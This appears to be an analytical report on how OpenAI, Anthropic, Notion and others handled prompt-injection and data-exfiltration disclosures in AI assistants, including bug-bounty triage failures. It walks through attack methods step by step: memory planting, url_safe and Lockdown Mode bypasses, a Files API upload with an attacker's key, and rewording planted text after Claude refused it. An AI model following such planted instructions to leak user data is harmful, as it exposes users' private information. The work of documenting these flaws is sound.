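OpenAI acknowledged this report on the day it arrived, 10 December, and added another person to the email exchange on 3 January. Tenable asked for an update five more times, the last on 4 March 2025. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists no reply to these requests and no fix. It also credits Rehberger with similar findings, published while Tenable was waiting.

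Tenable's second report was about memory. OpenAI had tried to isolate ChatGPT from malicious web pages by having a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, read the pages without access to the user's memories. Tenable found that planted text, for example in a blog comment, could make SearchGPT include instructions in its output, which ChatGPT then followed. An attacker could use this to plant memories and to extract them.

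Tenable had trouble delivering this report. When it asked for a security contact on 23 December, an automatic reply directed it to OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd. On 30 December Tenable said that it could not use the platform, and OpenAI answered that the programme was "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had the right email address, and Tenable sent the full report. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* does not explain why Tenable could not use Bugcrowd. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had accepted Tenable's url_safe report by email without objection. Tenable asked for a status update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and its timeline again lists no reply. It then published the flaw as unpatched.

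These timelines come from only one side, and OpenAI's engineers may have been working on fixes without telling Tenable. But a researcher who hears nothing for ten weeks cannot judge whether a longer embargo would protect anyone.

In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* reported seven findings, including these flaws. Tenable had already worked with OpenAI to fix some of them, but several could still be exploited in ChatGPT 5. One demonstration, on ChatGPT 4o, repeated the effect of SpAIware by planting a memory that leaked private information with every answer. Rehberger's attack had needed an app without the url_safe check, but Tenable's passed the check by using the trusted Bing links, so adding the check to every app would not have prevented it.

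Rehberger found another way past url_safe in August 2025 and describes it in Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. OpenAI strengthened the check around that time. *ZombieAgent*, from another security company, Radware, describes a separate attack that again let researchers receive every conversation between a user and ChatGPT.

### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

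OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* now describes the company's protection against such leaks in more detail. A mechanism called Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This addresses the harm more directly than checking a website's reputation, an approach whose weakness the Bing links exposed. Rehberger welcomed OpenAI's technical paper on its new protections and the company's openness about them.

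OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for users at higher risk on 13 February 2026. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and, from 4 June, to personal accounts. Lockdown Mode deterministically turns off or limits features that could leak data, including images in answers and live web access. OpenAI says most users don't need it. Willison (2026) approved of the design but pointed out that the setting implies ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied in effect that the loss of features is worthwhile only for people at elevated risk.

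Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around the setting. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, the preview runs in a restricted area that should not contact outside servers without the user's consent. Check Point found that a pop-up window opened from a preview could escape these restrictions and let an attacker steal messages from the conversation. In the desktop app, this required no click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covered it on 5 November. A week earlier, Parameter Labs had published a different flaw in the same previews, which allowed an attacker to take over the account of someone who opened a shared conversation.

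In both the bypass and the macOS leak, OpenAI had a working restriction, but data could leave through a part of the application that did not enforce it. But Lockdown Mode came with a published promise to limit outbound requests, so Check Point only had to show that it did not. OpenAI had made no comparable promise about who could write to ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger had recommended in 2024 that makers of AI applications document the security guarantees they can offer.

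### Planting memories in 2026

Lockdown Mode blocks the last stage of data theft, but according to an OpenAI help page, it does not keep prompt injections out of the content ChatGPT reads. It therefore does not settle the question Rehberger raised in May 2024.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a document can plant a false memory about the user. They paired realistic documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with 700 false memories, and used an automated search to find wording that worked across many of them. With a memory tool modelled on ChatGPT's, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour, and 91.5% of those meant to influence an agent's actions. A simpler attack, disguised as a user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time, so OpenAI's models had evidently become good at ignoring crude attempts.

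The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT website, using GPT-5.4, and 24 succeeded. They had picked attacks that already worked in their tests, so the result confirms that the real product was vulnerable but does not measure how often a typical attempt would succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same result on its own website, though it had resisted far more of the attacks in the main tests.

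Another experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues is directly relevant to the "model safety" label. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when they gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, with different memory tools and a different way of presenting documents. The weakness therefore lies partly in the application that OpenAI builds around the model, which the company can change without retraining the model.

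A complete fix is still difficult. Marking documents as untrusted and telling the model not to save memories from them reduced GPT-5.5's save rate to under 5% for preferences and behaviour, but GPT-5.4 still saved about 70%. In his first post, Embrace the Red had recommended letting the user decide before ChatGPT runs a tool in a conversation that contains untrusted text, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. That would be less convenient for users, and OpenAI decided against requiring confirmation for new memories.

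Closing the image channel also protects users less as ChatGPT gains the ability to act. A false memory might state that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address, and an agent relying on that memory could send files there weeks later during an ordinary task. In simulated agent tasks related to the false memory, GPT-5.5 acted on it 79% of the time when the memory was in its context.

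### How OpenAI handled each report

| Date of report | Flaw | OpenAI's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Leak through images | Little interest at first, by Rehberger's account | Partial fix after eight months, on the website only |
| May 2024 | Documents can write memories | Closed as "Model Safety Issue" | Attack still possible in 2026 |
| June 2024 | Planted memory leaks all later conversations | Label unknown | Leak closed in the macOS app after three months |
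| 10 December 2024 | url_safe trusts Bing links | Acknowledged the same day | No fix when Tenable published in 2025 |
| 30 December 2024 | Web comments can plant and extract memories | Referred to Bugcrowd, then accepted by email | No fix when Tenable published in 2025 |
| Unknown | Pop-up windows escape Lockdown Mode | Unknown | Fixed on 18 September 2026, before publication |

The url_safe report received the quickest recorded reply but was still open three months later, so a quick acknowledgement did not reliably predict a quick resolution. The published dates do not show whether OpenAI has become faster, because the account of the Lockdown Mode bypass omits the date Check Point reported it.

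OpenAI's categories have changed more clearly. Rehberger's June demonstration would presumably qualify for the company's new safety bounty if the attack was reliable enough. The May report would be less likely to qualify, because a false memory that has not yet affected anything is neither a leak nor a harmful action.

### Whether the demonstration caused the fix

The order of events suggests that Rehberger's demonstration prompted the fix. He had warned publicly in December 2023 that each new app would need its own check, but OpenAI shipped the macOS app without one. It added the check about three months after he sent a complete attack on that app. If OpenAI had considered the omission urgent before June, it could have copied a protection it already had.

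The evidence also fits a routine update. OpenAI may have planned to bring the check to all its apps and reached the macOS version in September. Timing can be misleading. In 2023, the day after demonstrating the image leak on a consenting volunteer, Rehberger noticed that ChatGPT's website had begun checking addresses, but OpenAI had almost certainly started that work before the demonstration. In July 2024, the planted text in his memory attack stopped working and he had to find new wording. OpenAI might have been responding to his June report or his public posts, or it might have changed the model for unrelated reasons.

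OpenAI's internal records could settle the matter if they show when engineers scheduled the repair and whether anyone cited the June report. Repair dates for the other apps would provide a rougher test. If OpenAI repaired the macOS app, which Rehberger attacked in his demonstration, well before an iPhone or Android app with the same omission, the demonstration probably affected its priorities. Embrace the Red gives a repair date only for macOS.

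Even if the demonstration prompted the fix, it did not win Rehberger's original argument. He had complained in May that strangers could write to a user's memory, but OpenAI's fix closed the route by which messages left the app. Tenable's experience also suggests that a working attack is not always enough. Tenable reported a specific, repairable fault in url_safe to OpenAI and was still asking for a reply three months later.

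## Claude's Files API: a report closed in an hour and reopened

On 25 October 2025, Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private data to a stranger. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue, the same label OpenAI had given his first report about ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger published his findings, and on 30 October he announced that Anthropic had changed its mind. In January and March 2026, other researchers showed that they could still take data out of Anthropic's products by the same route.

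### How a file reached the wrong account

Claude can write and run code for a user, for example to build a spreadsheet. The code runs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. By default, the sandbox could contact only a short list of approved sites, a setting Anthropic called "package managers only" after the services from which programmers download ready-made code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts how Rehberger read the list and noticed that the first entry was the address of Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude.

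Each request to the API includes a key, a secret string that identifies a customer's account. Customers can use the part called the Files API to store files in their accounts. The sandbox's network rules checked where a request was going, but not whose key it contained. An attack could therefore work as follows:

1. The attacker writes a document that contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
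2. The user asks Claude to summarise the document.
3. Claude follows the planted text, gathers private data and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
4. Claude runs code that uploads the file with the attacker's key. The network rules allow the upload because it is going to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's service stores the file in the account that the key identifies, which is the attacker's.

In his demonstration, Rehberger extracted the user's most recent conversation, which Claude could look up through a new memory feature. An attacker could upload several files of stolen data, each up to 30 megabytes.

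Rehberger's evidence was screenshots and a video. They show the attacker's file list empty before the attack. After the user asks for a summary, Rehberger refreshes the list, the stolen file appears, and he opens it in a chat from the attacker's account. Anthropic could presumably have confirmed the upload from its own records, because the stolen file was on its service, whereas the log of an image leak is usually on the researcher's server.

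The file list shows that the route was open, but not how often an attack would succeed. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but he had not recorded it. Claude then refused to follow his planted text for some time, partly because a visible key looked suspicious, so he had to rework the text. He did not publish the final wording.

### The closure and the reversal

The reply to Rehberger said that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" under the programme's policy and that Anthropic considered it a model safety issue. That view has some basis, since the attack fails if Claude ignores the planted text. But the theft also depended on a default network rule that Anthropic had chosen. Rehberger argued that this default was the vulnerability, and he distinguished safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries.

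Rehberger published within five days of his report, while the flaw was still open. Anthropic contacted him afterward, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. In an update to his post, he wrote that Anthropic had confirmed such data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He attributed the closure to "a process hiccup" that Anthropic would work on.

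The explanation is plausible, because an hour leaves little time to reproduce an attack that Claude often refuses, and a reviewer who saw the words "prompt injection" may have applied an exclusion for model behaviour. Rehberger does not say whether the reviewer worked for HackerOne or Anthropic. The order of events suggests that his post prompted the second look, though Anthropic might have caught the mistake in a routine check. SecurityWeek asked Anthropic whether it planned to prevent such attacks, but its article contains no answer.

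Anthropic's correction covered data exfiltration but apparently not tampering with a user's data. In March 2026, Rehberger reported that text in an image could make Claude save false memories about a user. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* records that this report was also ultimately treated as a safety issue. As suggested, Rehberger sent it to a separate address for model flaws, but he never received a response. He later tried the attack ten times on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and it succeeded five times. Anthropic thus made much the same distinction as OpenAI had in 2024, treating stolen conversations as a security issue and false memories as a safety issue.

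### Whether a documented risk can be a vulnerability

Anthropic had warned users about this general kind of leak. Its help page *Create and edit files with Claude* explains that planted instructions can trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and recommends that users monitor Claude and "stop it if you see it using or accessing data unexpectedly". Rehberger quoted this advice in his October post and proposed a technical fix instead, letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

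A vendor can make a serious argument that a data leak it warned about is not a vulnerability. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability depends on a broken guarantee. A company that openly says a feature may leak data has arguably not guaranteed confidentiality, and people who use the feature have accepted the risk. The warning is also honest, since prompt injection has no complete fix. Users who disliked the risk could turn off network access.

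The argument fits this case poorly. Network access was on by default for some plans, so many users had never chosen it. Those who looked at the setting saw "package managers only", which Rehberger thought they might take to mean it was secure. Anthropic describes the setting on its help page as one that "balances functionality with security". From this wording, a customer could reasonably conclude that Claude might download the wrong package, but not that it could upload a private conversation to another customer's account.

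Watching Claude is also a weak protection. The user would have to read the code while waiting for a summary, notice an unfamiliar key and stop Claude before the upload finished. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering article from May 2026, reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic concluded that this kind of supervision is fallible, even though most Claude Code users are developers who can read the commands.

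Rehberger's fix did not require anyone to pay attention. It would also have removed little that customers wanted, since few people need Claude to upload their files to someone else's account. It might have inconvenienced a developer testing a program with a second key.

HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* separate the severity of a flaw from the vendor's decision about whether to fix it. HackerOne is discussing flaws that let one user open another's records by supplying the right identifier, but the reasoning also applies here, because a vendor can accept a risk without denying that a vulnerability exists. If Anthropic had wanted to take that position in October, HackerOne's "Informative" label would have fit better than "out of scope".

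Anthropic's engineers later described the same leak in another product under the heading "Risk we missed". Anthropic had warned on its help page that data could leak through network requests, but had not told users that the approved list included a way to reach other people's accounts. A documented risk can therefore still be a vulnerability, at least when an attacker can bypass a limit that the vendor told users to rely on.

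### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read and change files in a folder the user selects. Two days later, PromptArmor showed that Cowork had the flaw Rehberger had reported. In its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches Claude a task. The skill contains hidden text with an attacker's key. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account, without ever asking for approval.

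PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account, although it was known to be more resistant to prompt injection. A stronger model might have made the theft harder, but the upload was still possible.

PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it. It does not mention reporting the flaw privately itself. It justified publishing by arguing that a demonstration would help Cowork's users recognise suspicious actions, which Anthropic had told them to watch for. It also agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to do this. Publishing probably gave attackers little new information, because Rehberger had described the route about eleven weeks earlier.

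Anthropic corrected its mistake about scope after five days but did not fix the vulnerability before releasing Cowork. A vendor that accepts a report as in scope commits to considering it, but may still put other work ahead of the repair. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic said it planned to change Cowork's virtual machine (the simulated computer in which the agent's code runs) and how it interacts with the API, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, published on 16 January.

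### What Anthropic fixed, and when

Anthropic described the completed fix in its May article. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, now runs inside Cowork's virtual machine and inspects every request to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that contain the credential issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October. Anthropic credits "a third-party disclosure" without naming anyone. Willison (2026) recognised the attack as the Files API route he had covered before, and praised Anthropic for documenting its sandboxes in such detail.

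The incident led the engineers to see each entry on the approved list as permission to do anything a program can do at that address, rather than as a safe destination. In this case, that included uploading files to any customer's account. Rehberger had similarly warned that other sites on the default list might allow the same kind of theft.

The engineers also write that defences in the model could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. But Claude had repeatedly refused Rehberger's planted text and treated the key as suspicious. Those defences slowed him down without stopping him, so there is still good reason to put the block in the network rules.

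The repair covers only Cowork. Anthropic explains that its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests, so the check has to run inside the virtual machine. Each product therefore needs its own protection, as OpenAI's apps did when they relied on the url_safe check. Anthropic's article does not describe a similar repair for the claude.ai website, where Rehberger first found the flaw.

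The route through the Files API was still open in early 2026. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how the security company Oasis Security stole a user's past conversations from claude.ai with default settings and no connected tools. Oasis hid instructions in a link that pre-filled the user's message, then extracted the conversations through the Files API. Anthropic had fixed the flaw that allowed the hidden instructions by the time Oasis published on 18 March. Oasis wrote that the remaining issues were "currently being addressed", and it left that wording in place when it updated the page on 27 May. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* (2026) also reported in March that work on the Files API was unfinished.

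Oasis used the route again in a follow-up about Claude's desktop app. A malicious link could open the app and submit a message before the user had reviewed it. Anthropic stopped the automatic submission, and Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* gives the version number of the repaired app. The report mentions no repair for the Files API and says Claude "can still reach" Anthropic's API and upload files to an attacker's account. That sentence may describe Claude as it was when Oasis ran its tests, but the report also notes that Anthropic had since fixed another part of the attack.

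Anthropic therefore closed the route in Cowork between mid-January and late May 2026, three to seven months after Rehberger's report. The public record shows that work on closing it in claude.ai was under way, but includes no completion date. A researcher with two accounts could test whether the route is still open there by asking Claude in one account to upload a harmless file to the other.

### Ayush Paul's report and the "already known" answer

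In July 2026, Anthropic accepted that Ayush Paul's finding was real but refused him a bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the problem.

Paul found a flaw in web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, to stop Claude from opening an address with private data written into it. But as Willison (2026) explains, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out facts about the user by following them. Claude's choice of links revealed the user's details to Paul's server, even though Claude never composed an address. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links found on pages it had fetched.

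Hackaday's *This Week In Security* gives the same account of Anthropic's answer. The claim may well be true. Anthropic tests its own products, and two capable people who examine the same rule may find the same gap. Google also lists internal discovery as a reason to close a report. But the proof would be in Anthropic's private records, and Anthropic saves money if researchers accept the claim. The timing of the repair doesn't show whether the claim is true, because Anthropic might have planned the repair before Paul's report or started it afterwards.

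Anthropic's claim to have identified the problem is also unclear. An engineer might have demonstrated the whole attack or only noted that following links was risky. Anthropic had stated in its public developer documentation since at least September 2025 that the tool could open addresses found in earlier fetches, and had warned of some remaining risk. Willison quoted that documentation at the time but still concluded that an attacker couldn't use the tool in the consumer app to steal data. Because an expert could know this rule without seeing the attack it allowed, evidence that Anthropic knew the rule would not show that it knew of Paul's attack.

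Outsiders could check a similar claim that spring. On 3 April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan reported a way around the network restrictions in Claude Code, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said it had published the repair in a public code repository on 27 March and shipped it to users on 31 March. Because the repaired component was open source, anyone can compare the date of the code change with the date of the report, whereas a change on Anthropic's own servers usually leaves no public code to inspect. Guan still objected that Anthropic had issued no CVE and had not mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

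The platforms give researchers little help with such claims. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets the vendor decide whether a researcher may see the earlier report. The bug bounty platform Cantina does not let researchers see it, according to Rao's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree*. Vendors have good reason to keep the earlier report secret, since it may describe a flaw they haven't fixed or belong to another researcher who wants it kept private.

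A vendor could make its claim that it already knew of a flaw easier to believe without publishing the details. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* advises clients of the platform Intigriti to give its triage team a list of known flaws. The team could then confirm that a flaw was on the list before a researcher reported it. Bugcrowd's *Enabling and Sharing Known Issues* describes a feature that shows researchers known flaws by category, though a category may be too broad to show whether two findings are the same. A vendor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each internal finding when its staff record it. The finding would stay secret, and the vendor could later release the original text to prove that it existed when the fingerprint was published.

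For newly public vulnerabilities, HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* allows a company to withhold payment if it is already working on a repair, but recommends acknowledging that the researcher found the flaw independently. Neither Willison nor Hackaday reports whether Anthropic was already working on a repair, which is a stricter condition than having identified a problem.

Anthropic's answer also leaves open how long users were at risk after its staff found the flaw. If they found it a few days before Paul did, the delay was ordinary. If they found it months earlier, Anthropic knowingly left people's personal details exposed, and no outside researcher could have set a deadline. A vendor that cites prior knowledge as a reason not to pay should at least give the date it learned of the flaw.

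## OpenAI's API logs and Notion AI: reports rejected at triage

A vendor that runs its bug bounty through a platform may never see reports that the platform's triagers reject. In December 2025, Bugcrowd closed PromptArmor's report of a leak through OpenAI's API logs, and HackerOne closed PromptArmor's report of a leak in Notion AI, the assistant in a workplace app for documents and databases. By PromptArmor's account, neither report reached the vendor, and each vendor acknowledged the flaw after PromptArmor published it. Two similar reports, about the email app Superhuman and OpenAI's agent Codex, led to fixes before publication.

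| Product | Reported | First decision | Published | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API logs | 17 November 2025 | Bugcrowd closed the report on 4 December | By 22 January 2026 | Under way on 22 January, completion date unknown |
| Superhuman | 5 December 2025 | Superhuman escalated the report on 8 December | 12 January 2026 | First patch on 9 December |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | HackerOne closed the report on 29 December | 7 January 2026 | Night of 7 January |
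| Codex | 21 April 2026 | HackerOne validated the report on 14 May | 21 May 2026 | By 21 May |

Nearly all these dates come from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of companies' AI suppliers and so benefits from publicity.

### A blocked answer that leaked from the log

Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models can read past conversations in a log on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows how this log could leak data that the developer's own app had protected. PromptArmor built a mock tool for bank staff who check customers' identities. The tool gave the model a customer's private details along with web text containing an instruction that PromptArmor had planted.

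The model followed the instruction and put the customer's details in an image's address. A second model judged the answer malicious, and the app blocked it. But developers are likely to review answers their app has flagged. When the developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the image, and the developer's browser sent the customer's identity and financial details to the attacker's server.

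Other defences in the app had the same gap. If an app removes images from answers, for example, the user may see an empty reply and click "thumbs down", which again gives the developer a reason to open the log. PromptArmor found that several of OpenAI's tools for building and previewing apps also loaded images from any address.

PromptArmor sent Bugcrowd step-by-step instructions on 20 November and answered questions on each of three later days. Bugcrowd then closed the report as "Not applicable". Its triagers had spent longer on the report than the hour it took to close Rehberger's Claude ticket.

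There is a case for that decision, since the attack requires an app that handles private data, a poisoned source and a developer who opens the right log. A triager could also hold the developer responsible for sending private data to OpenAI. But the developer could not control how OpenAI's website displayed the log, and OpenAI could stop the leak there without changing the model. A triager could also have easily tested the central claim without a mock bank, by asking a model to write a reference to a harmless image, opening the log and checking whether the browser requested the image.

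OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026, the day Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) covered the flaw. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said a fix was under way. In July, PromptArmor's article still described the fix as unfinished, though PromptArmor may not have updated the article.

OpenAI said it had not seen the report because Bugcrowd had triaged it. That is hard to reconcile with its CVE policy, in which OpenAI promises that its own security team will investigate reports to validate them. PromptArmor might have reached that team by email, since OpenAI's security contact file from April 2025 listed an address below the link to Bugcrowd. But a few months earlier, OpenAI had told Tenable that Bugcrowd was the only way to get help.

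In an angry, one-sided account, another researcher, posting as bflesch, made a similar complaint about an earlier ChatGPT flaw. He wrote that Bugcrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots but would not run the one command that reproduced the flaw or forward his report to OpenAI. He said OpenAI fixed the flaw after it gained attention on the forum Hacker News.

### Notion saved the edit before asking

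Notion AI can edit a user's documents, and it asks for approval when an edit involves an untrusted website. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* shows that an attacker could steal data before the user answered. In the demonstration, a recruiter uploads a candidate's CV and asks the assistant to update a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the CV makes the assistant add an image whose address contains the tracker's contents. By the time Notion asks whether the user trusts the site, it has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image. The attacker receives salary expectations and comments on candidates even if the user says no.

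HackerOne acknowledged the report on December 24 and asked for a different write-up, which PromptArmor sent the same day. HackerOne closed the report as "Not Applicable" on December 29, and PromptArmor published its findings on January 7. Notion contacted PromptArmor directly that day, explained that HackerOne had triaged the report before it reached Notion's staff, and had a fix running that night.

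The closure appears to contradict Notion's rules. The 16 December 2025 version of Notion's bounty policy required reports of prompt injection to demonstrate a security impact, such as data leaving the workspace, and PromptArmor had demonstrated this. But the requirement was within a long list of exclusions, in the same item that ruled out prompts designed to produce inappropriate answers. The list also excluded "any attacks against Notion's users" and missing best practices in Content Security Policy, the browser restriction that PromptArmor recommended as part of the fix. A hurried triager could have found several reasons to reject the report. PromptArmor does not say which reason HackerOne gave.

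Notion's disclosure policy also made such a mistake hard to correct. Notion accepted disclosures only through HackerOne (Notion, 2025). A researcher who disagreed with a closure could ask HackerOne to mediate, but Notion refused to review closed reports sent to its security address or support staff "under any circumstances". Notion kept this rule when it revised the policy in February 2026, after the dispute. PromptArmor does not mention trying mediation.

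Such a rule is sensible because without it, everyone with a rejected report would write to Notion's staff, who had hired HackerOne to read those reports for them. But it also meant that Notion would learn of a wrongly rejected report only if HackerOne reconsidered or the researcher published. Notion's *AI governance and security* describes deadlines for dealing with security findings and a programme against prompt injection and data exfiltration, neither of which helps if a report never reaches the company.

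Notion already knew about this kind of attack. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that in September 2025, after an earlier demonstration of a leak from its AI agents, Notion said it had improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in file attachments. Three months later, PromptArmor planted its instruction in an attachment. Notion's January fix covered the unsafe document edits. PromptArmor had also described a leak in Notion Mail's drafting assistant but does not say whether Notion fixed it.

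Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026), a security practitioner's newsletter, called the two-week timeline very short, especially over the holidays, but concluded that the flaw would still exist if PromptArmor had not published. Nobody can be sure of that, since another researcher might have reported the flaw or Notion might have found it. But Notion's staff learned of the flaw and repaired it on the day PromptArmor published, so the evidence that publication caused the fix is much stronger than for ChatGPT's memory, where OpenAI took three months to act on a report it had received. PromptArmor also gave attackers the method while the flaw was open, which exposed Notion's users for some hours and perhaps OpenAI's customers for months.

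### What a triager can check

Platforms sell triage because most reports are of no use to the vendor. The search software company Elastic has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne, and its analysts spend most of their time on reports they will close as informative or not applicable. An analyst may have to set up a whole test environment to check a claim.

A platform's triager does this work for products that other companies built. The triager has the report and the vendor's written scope, and can usually try the attack as an ordinary user could. The vendor's engineers can also consult the source code, server records and colleagues who know what the feature was supposed to do. The software company Splunk argues that product knowledge makes AI-assisted review of reports useful, and this is probably true of human review too. Someone who knew how Notion saved edits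 would have recognised that the approval box appeared too late. A triager without that knowledge might conclude from the on-screen warning that the protection worked.

The public measures of a bounty programme reward speed. HackerOne lists response targets among its criteria for a programme's success, and Notion's were three business days for a first response and ten for triage. HackerOne's triagers met both targets in the PromptArmor case but reached the wrong decision, so a vendor that looked only at response times would have seen no sign of a problem. Response figures describe whole programmes, so they don't prove that individual triagers are pressured to close reports.

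AI products make triage harder because one report can fit several categories. PromptArmor conceded that prompt injection flaws are hard to classify under existing schemes. In the OpenAI case, the planted text came from a website, the model wrote the harmful address, another company's app blocked the answer, and OpenAI's log viewer released the data. A triager who focused on what the model wrote would see the problem as model behaviour. In July 2024, OpenAI's bounty rules barred researchers from reporting such issues through Bugcrowd. If Bugcrowd's staff were still applying a similar rule in late 2025, they might have rejected the report because of the first two steps, without properly considering the log viewer.

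Triagers also have good reason to doubt claims that a model has leaked something. In May 2025, the researcher requilence (2025) told OpenAI that a model's reply contained someone else's data. The model had in fact received an empty input and invented the reply, and the researcher later apologised for the mistake. OpenAI's security team first explained this in July, the morning after he posted a warning on Hacker News. Before language models, security teams seldom had to ask whether software had invented what looked like another customer's record. PromptArmor's reports did not have this problem, because a triager could plant a known piece of text and check whether it reached the server.

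### Ten thousand reports a month

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, explains in *Needle problem?* (2026) that the company designed its triage queues to err towards accepting invalid reports, so that triagers would almost never dismiss a real vulnerability. An invalid report takes an hour to review, but rejecting a valid one discourages the researcher from reporting again and leaves the flaw open, and the next person to find it may not report it.

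That design gives every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which works only while few plausible reports are wrong. Ellis argues that this is no longer the case because reports take almost no effort to write with AI. Triagers can close obvious rubbish quickly. The reports that waste the most time are those that look real and take a skilled person an hour to disprove.

Microsoft has published unusually frank figures, which Ellis heard in a conference talk. Its submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still about 2,400 reports a month. Disproving them at an hour each would occupy about fifteen engineers full-time. Microsoft employs its own triagers, whereas a platform does this work for many customers and has commercial reasons not to publicise how much of it is wasted.

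In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of triage, Tony Lee, acknowledges that the volume of reports has created "real short-term challenges", though he believes it has also made the company more efficient. HackerOne now uses AI to check reports too. *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, an Anthropic customer story about HackerOne's AI system, gives the time needed to validate a report as five minutes, down from twenty. That may be plenty for a familiar flaw in a web form, but it would not have been enough for PromptArmor's log report, about which Bugcrowd still had questions after nine days.

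Some programmes have stopped paying or closed. Splunk lists the open-source project curl, which ended its paid bounty, and two companies, Superthread and Winston AI, which closed their programmes, though Winston AI did so temporarily. More commonly, according to Ellis, programmes restrict who may submit and how, for example by limiting AI-assisted reports or researchers with low reputations. He accepts these restrictions as a temporary measure but opposes them as a permanent answer, because a real vulnerability is still a risk to users however busy the triagers are. He also accepts some of the blame, saying that the industry sold security to customers who didn't much care about it, competed on the number of reports and then needed more reports to make up for thin profits.

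The flood of reports is a weaker explanation for the PromptArmor closures than it first appears. Microsoft's and Elastic's figures describe 2026, after both platforms had made their decisions. Volume was already rising when HackerOne (2025) announced a 540% increase in prompt injection vulnerabilities on its platform, but that increase should also have made its triagers more familiar with such reports. Bugcrowd's staff had time for PromptArmor's report, since they corresponded with the firm for more than a week.

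Two wrong decisions also don't show how often triagers err. OpenAI's security programme on Bugcrowd had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, so many valid reports do get through. To estimate the error rate, a vendor's own engineers would need to reread a random sample of the reports that the platform had closed. If a sample of 200 contained four real flaws, the vendor would know that roughly one closure in fifty was a mistake.

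### Superhuman and Codex

Superhuman already restricted where its email app could load images from, but its list of approved addresses included docs.google.com. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, PromptArmor used an image address on that site to submit a Google Form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, planted text in one email, even an unopened one, made the assistant send other emails to the attacker's form. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

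PromptArmor sent its report on a Friday night, and Superhuman acknowledged it that evening. On Monday the company escalated the report and turned off the vulnerable features, and on Tuesday it released its first patch. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January. Superhuman patched those within a week, and PromptArmor published the next day by agreement with the company. In his post on the flaw, Willison also credited Superhuman with treating it as the high-priority incident it was.

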